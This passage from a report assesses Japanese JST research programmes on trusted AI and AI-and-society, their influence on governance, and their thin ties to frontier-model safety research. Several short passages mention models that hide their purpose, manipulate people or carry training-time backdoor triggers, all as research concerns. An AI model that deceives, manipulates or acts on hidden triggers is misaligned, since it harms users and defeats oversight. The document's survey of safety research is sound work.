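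### How the projects adapted to generative AI

Aizawa asked every team to check its yearly plan against the latest developments in AI. Ito's team rebuilt parts of its agents to use the new language models, which were much better at conversation. Kashima's team, which studies how large groups of people can work with AI, began to treat language models as the AI partner and ran a data-analysis contest that used them. Ministries suddenly wanted advice from Echizen's team, which also spoke at a meeting of G7 interior and security ministers.

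Most of these teams used generative AI as a better tool for work they had already planned, or saw it as a more urgent reason to do that work. Inui's team also studied the models themselves. The midway panel praised the speed of these changes and asked the teams not to feel bound by their original plans in the second half either. Aizawa acknowledged that the worldwide effort on trusted AI had grown far beyond the scale of her area. She argued that basic questions remained open, such as what counts as fair or what it means to understand an explanation.

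### The dispute over what "trusted" means

The area's main conceptual problem came from its freedom to define trust. The first of the 2024 group discussions made no progress because some teams talked only about how well their systems performed, while others were thinking about the users.

Aizawa then adopted a distinction from Fukushima's seminars between the truster, who relies on an AI system, and the system itself. Trustworthiness is a quality of the system that data can support, while trust is the person's own judgement, which may have no evidence behind it. People may rely on a poor system because it sounds confident, or ignore a good one because they dislike machines.

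Two of the area's projects differ in whether they study the AI system or the person using it. JST's *Trusted quality AI systems* describes Shinya Takamaeda's work on AI that runs across many devices. His team judges the system by its privacy, fairness, adaptability and energy efficiency. Seiji Yamada's team has developed software that tracks the choices people make while working with AI, detects when they rely on it too much or too little, and gives them a cue to reconsider. The team has built a prototype for doctors who read chest X-rays.

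Most teams accepted the distinction easily, and Aizawa reported that teams concerned only with quality were starting to widen their goals. The midway panel credited her with clarifying the idea but found that a few teams still assumed better quality alone would lead to trusted AI.

The panel's criticism is fair, but research on quality is still justified. Aizawa pointed out that in infrastructure, performance may be the main reason people trust a system, so performance and trust are hard to separate. A team can reasonably spend five years on reliability alone if it says that reliability is what it means by trust. Takeuchi's test, for example, is valuable even if some doctors misread the p-value, but it would be wrong to assume that none will. The panel asked the area to publish each technology with the definition of trust behind it, the conditions under which it works and the limits of what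 it can guarantee.

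## JST's influence on AI governance and its ties to frontier-model safety research

HITE, the RISTEX research area on AI and society, gave JST its most visible links with AI policy. It was also cheap. Its 24 research projects and ten preliminary studies had direct costs of 787 million yen over eight years, about as much as two and a half projects in the Trusted AI area. Jiro Kokuryo of Keio University supervised HITE, and his final report (December 2023) lists the outside roles of its researchers. These are the main government posts:

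| Researcher | HITE grant | Direct costs (million yen) | Government body and date of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisa Ema | Nov 2016 – Mar 2020 | 34.6 | Communications ministry's AI council, Oct 2016; Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Council, May 2023 |
| Fumio Shimpo | Nov 2016 – Mar 2020 | 45.6 | Communications ministry's AI council, Oct 2016 |
| Isamu Yamamoto | Oct 2018 – Mar 2022 | 67.0 | Communications ministry's AI council, Oct 2016 |
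| Hiroshi Nakagawa | Jan 2020 – Mar 2023 | 24.0 | The same council's AI governance group, Nov 2018; Fair Trade Commission's group on digital markets, July 2020 |
| Tatsuhiko Inatani | Jan 2020 – Sep 2023 | 25.3 | Industry ministry's group on new governance models, by Aug 2020 |

Most of these people were appointed before their HITE grants began, so the grants did not get them their posts. Ema and Shimpo joined the communications ministry's council a month before their grants began, Yamamoto two years before and Nakagawa more than a year before. Ema joined the AI Strategy Council three years after her grant ended. The grant may have helped her reputation, but nearly seven years of advising the ministry would have helped it too.

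HITE's managers belonged to the same circle. Hideaki Shiroyama, the deputy supervisor, chaired one of the council's subcommittees, and Kokuryo presented HITE to a Cabinet Office panel in July 2016, before HITE had funded any projects. *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書* (Inatani and Asada, 2021) lists the 12 members of an academic committee on robot law and ethics, six of whom led HITE projects.

HITE is more likely to have affected what these advisers said than whether they were appointed. Kokuryo argued that the government's councils existed to discuss AI and needed continuing research to support their discussions. The best way to test that argument is to trace one piece of research into a policy document.

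### From a liability project to a ministry report

In 2017 HITE chose three separate proposals on who is responsible when an AI system causes an accident. One came from psychology, one from philosophy, and one, led by the roboticist Minoru Asada, dealt with law. HITE brought the teams together, and in November 2018 it helped run a meeting on self-driving cars and criminal liability for about 80 participants, including lawyers and officials. Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University who worked on Asada's project, then won his own grant for a joint project with Cardiff University. JST's *Rule of Law in the Age of AI* explains that the joint project starts from the idea that liability law in both Japan and Britain assumes people are independent and act by free will.

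Inatani argued that this assumption fails when a person and a machine act together. The law can hold the user of a self-driving car responsible, but that requires users to resist influences they may not notice. It can hold the designer responsible instead, but designers cannot predict everything a learning system will do. If either faces criminal punishment, people may avoid useful technology altogether. He wanted the law to keep adjusting both the technology and people's duties as experience accumulates.

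The project tested parts of this argument. One experiment found that the better a machine performs, the harder it is for people to manage its remaining risks, because they are bad at noticing rare failures. A legal duty to supervise the machine would therefore be least useful where the machine is most reliable. In surveys about self-driving accidents, Japanese respondents assigned more blame in total than British respondents and spread it over less clearly defined causes.

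Inatani presented a redesign of liability law to the industry ministry's group in August 2020. His publication record lists three project papers in Japanese law journals in March 2022. In August 2022, the ministry published the third of its *Governance Innovation* reports, on "agile governance", an approach in which regulators set goals and keep revising the rules. According to Inatani's final project report, the ministry's third report cites one of his papers on liability, and the project's papers were part of the theoretical basis for all three *Governance Innovation* reports.

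The citation is a traceable link from JST's money to a policy document. However, Inatani belonged to the group behind the reports, so the ministry would have heard his views without the grant. JST paid for the research that supported those views. The claim about all three reports is also hard to accept in full, because the first came out in July 2020, only six months after his project began, and probably drew more on his earlier work, some of it with Asada.

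In their May 2024 evaluation, HITE's managers claimed more for the project than Inatani did, crediting it with proposing the concept of agile governance. But the World Economic Forum had published a white paper called *Agile Governance* in January 2018. The project made a narrower contribution, a theory of liability to go with the approach.

The same evaluation found that the project had still not fully worked out its proposals for specific laws. It also warned that developers might become careless if they assume they can always fix problems later, especially when companies keep their algorithms secret. The government had made agile governance one of its principles for digital reform in December 2021, but neither that principle nor the ministry's reports changed liability law.

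### HITE's survey and its final evaluation

Kokuryo's team surveyed HITE's projects in October and November 2023, and 16 of the 24 replied. Eleven said their research would not have happened without HITE, 13 said it had widened their network of researchers, and 11 said it had brought them contacts outside research.

The first figure is weaker than it looks, partly because eight projects did not reply. If none of them agreed, the share would be 46% of all projects, and if all of them did, it would be 79%. Eight of the 16 projects that replied said that HITE had sped up their research, so at least three must have chosen both answers, which contradict each other. The respondents also had an interest in the result, because the report containing the survey asks for continued funding. Still, this kind of work had few other funders in 2016, so it is plausible that many projects depended on HITE.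 Respondents were not asked whether their projects had changed policy.

HITE's central goal was a "co-evolution platform", meaning the people, methods and meeting places that would let society and technology adapt to each other. In March 2019, RISTEX's evaluation committee warned that the platform's final form was unclear and that HITE had no concrete route to influencing policy. Kokuryo answered in 2023 that HITE itself was the platform. In its final evaluation, the committee found the goal too vague to judge whether HITE had achieved it, and saw no prospect yet of the platform continuing after HITE closed.

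This is better evidence than the reviews of single projects because, although RISTEX appointed the committee, none of its members had a stake in HITE. The goal was vague because nobody knew in 2016 which problems AI would cause, and the committee accepted that an open goal may have attracted more varied proposals. By 2019, though, HITE could have set simpler tests, such as how many ministries or companies used its methods.

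The platform worked best inside JST. Reviewers of a JST project that connects brains to AI wanted more attention to ethics, and in 2019 JST's staff asked HITE for help. Some HITE members feared they would seem to be shielding the scientists from criticism, so the two sides first agreed on rules about independence and costs. They then surveyed 2,000 members of the public and 108 researchers and published a joint statement on the ethical problems.

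HITE also spent two years working with a Moonshot programme on remotely operated avatars, trying to redefine productivity so that employing less productive workers would not lower it. The resulting measure divides output by the whole population instead of by the amount of labour, which is close to the output per person that economists already use.

Kokuryo considered three ways to keep the platform running. An independent association would need a rich and reliable sponsor, university courses would depend on each university, and JST could not easily host a permanent unit. He therefore asked RISTEX to keep funding similar research areas. HITE's main successor is RInCA, a RISTEX programme on the ethical, legal and social issues of science and technology in general. Inatani has a follow-on project there, but AI projects now compete with projects on other technologies for the programme's money.

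Kokuryo also complained about how Japan prepares for international talks on AI. Officials change jobs often, so the country relies on researchers for continuity. He had heard that most of them do this work as volunteers, but he gave no figures. If he is right, JST pays for research that helps the government negotiate but not for the time researchers spend advising it.

### Whether CRDS shaped the objectives

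CRDS, JST's strategy centre, is meant to influence policy earlier, by proposing research topics to the ministries. In 2018 it published one proposal on information technology for group decisions and another on software engineering for safe and reliable AI. Both topics appear in MEXT's "Trusted AI" objective, which the ministry first shared with JST as a draft in October 2019. A third proposal, on combining deep learning with symbolic reasoning, matches another of the objective's aims but came out only in March 2020, the same month as the objective.

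The order of events and the overlap in subject are consistent with CRDS having influenced MEXT, but they don't prove it, because MEXT justified the objective by citing the government's 2019 principles and AI strategy. Most likely, those documents provided the political reason for the objective and CRDS helped define the research topics.

CRDS's influence on JST's own programmes is better documented. According to the 2019 evaluation of HITE, CRDS's earlier work on "Reality 2.0" contributed to HITE's preliminary study. In her 2025 report on the Trusted AI area, Aizawa credits Fukushima, the CRDS fellow whose seminars helped her teams define trust, with helping to organise a session for researchers on AI governance policy and quality guidelines.

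### Frontier-model safety in the project lists

Frontier-model safety research examines whether the most capable AI models have dangerous abilities or deceive people, how to test for this, and how to align the models with human intentions. None of the 12 projects in the Trusted AI area is mainly about any of these. The closest in theme mostly deal with how people use AI. Echizen's team studies fakes that people make with it, and Yamada's studies doctors who trust it too much or too little. JST chose all 12 before ChatGPT's release, so their topics are weak evidence of its present priorities.

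The CREST area on people and AI living together is a fairer test, because its first projects date from 2025. JST's *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System* describes six of them, and none of the descriptions mentions deception by models, dangerous capabilities or alignment. Four of the projects deal with trust and fake news, a digital "twin" that helps people change their habits, simulations for planning local services, and communication by body language. The other two are closer to frontier-model safety.

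Daisuke Bekki of Ochanomizu University leads a project to check the reasoning of large language models. In *The Nexus of Human-LLM Interaction*, Bekki describes a "linguistic pipeline" that analyses the grammar of a text, turns its meaning into logical formulas and uses a theorem prover to test whether a conclusion follows. Language experts can read each step. The pipeline will also serve as a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training so that the model learns to reason better. The project runs to March 2031, and its planned uses include fact-checking and reviewing contracts.

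This could help with one part of alignment, which is finding reliable ways to judge a model's work. But the pipeline only tests whether an argument is valid, and a model can give a valid argument while hiding its purpose or pursuing a harmful goal. The project would need other methods to detect either.

Kazunori Terada's project at Gifu University develops AI that infers what people think and feel, then proposes solutions that suit everyone involved. AI with this ability could also manipulate people. The project promises psychiatric safety and respect for users' autonomy, which addresses part of that danger. However, it aims to make a helpful system safe and does not test whether existing models manipulate people.

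The new area also draws on the same community as JST's earlier programmes. Kazutoshi Sasahara, who leads the project on fake news, was a senior member of Echizen's team, and Echizen is now his collaborator. Terada has organised conference sessions with Yamada, and Asada, who led a HITE project, is working on the digital twin. This continuity lets good research continue from one programme to the next, but it makes a sudden move into frontier-model safety less likely. JST does not publish the proposals it rejects, so it is unclear whether few researchers proposed such work or reviewers turned it down.

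### Foreign partners

The Trusted AI area had trouble finding partners abroad. It invited joint French-Japanese proposals in 2021 and 2022, received eight and chose none. In June 2023 it began looking for a partner at the US National Science Foundation, and in 2024 two of its researchers attended an event for the foundation's AI institutes at Carnegie Mellon University. The area's managers then concluded that a suitable partner would be hard to find there, but decided to keep looking for other ways to work with researchers abroad.

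The midway panel advised the area to consider working with large US technology companies and with the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta started in 2023. The panel wanted the area to be better known internationally and did not mention frontier-model safety. The advice still matters for safety because only the companies that build the strongest closed models can give researchers full access to them. Researchers at one such company, Google DeepMind, have cited the work of Ito's team, a Trusted AI project, but that work is about helping groups reach agreement.

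A more promising link is with CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that told JST it was considering cooperation on AI. CIFAR runs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute and is a partner in the UK alignment fund. In early 2025 Aizawa was still waiting to see whether their interests matched.

Formal partnerships are only a rough measure of JST's involvement, because it funds research but does not run laboratories. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, works with research bodies such as NII, RIKEN and AIST, a national institute for industrial technology. JST has funded researchers at all three, and those researchers could contribute to the AI Safety Institute without JST being involved.

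### Evidence on the other side

Inui's team has done a good deal of research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, including work on whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. The criticism that JST has weak ties to frontier-model safety research is therefore too strong if it covers interpretability. The team's work also shows that a university group can do relevant research on a CREST grant, which is far too small to train a frontier model but enough to study models that others have released.

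JST also funds some work on AI security. Takamaeda's team studied backdoor attacks on AI systems that many devices train together. In these attacks, someone tampers with the training so that the model later misbehaves when triggered. JST also manages part of the K Program, a national programme on technologies important for economic security, which includes AI security as a theme. This research protects models from human attackers. Some of its methods may also help to find hidden behaviour that nobody planted, but researchers studying deceptive models also have to explain why a model would develop such behaviour in ordinary training.

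Ryota Kanai, who manages one of the Moonshot projects that worked with HITE, is a more direct link. His company, Araya, organised a conference on AI alignment in Tokyo in March 2023 with Conjecture, a British start-up. HITE's final report cites an interview with Kanai about alignment, but nothing in it suggests that JST paid for the conference, so the event is evidence of Kanai's interest rather than of a JST programme. The report takes its definition of alignment from Wikipedia and calls the subject a design problem for developers that needs more discussion. Alignment was evidently still new to HITE's managers at the end of 2023.

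The strongest defence of JST is that other Japanese bodies work on frontier-model safety. The AI Safety Institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them to find weaknesses. NII's centre for language models, which MEXT supports separately, does more technical work. In a summary of its research from July 2025 to March 2026, NII describes studies of how models memorise their training data, a test of factual accuracy and a method for checking mathematical reasoning.

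This division of labour means JST doesn't need to build large language models, but it doesn't fill the whole gap. NII's summary mentions no work on deception or dangerous capabilities. Elsewhere in Japan, "AI safety" doesn't always refer to frontier models. For example, under an AI safety project of the industrial research agency NEDO, AIST built a prototype that helps doctors diagnose disease from tissue samples. This work is closer to JST's medical projects than to the study of frontier models.

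The government has since become more concerned about the most capable models. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reports that a draft revision of the national AI plan, released that June, warns of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The draft proposes working more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers. It also supports tools for detecting AI-generated content, which Echizen's team has been developing since 2020. To fund most other work on frontier risks, JST would need either a new objective from MEXT or a supervisor willing to interpret the 2025 objective broadly.
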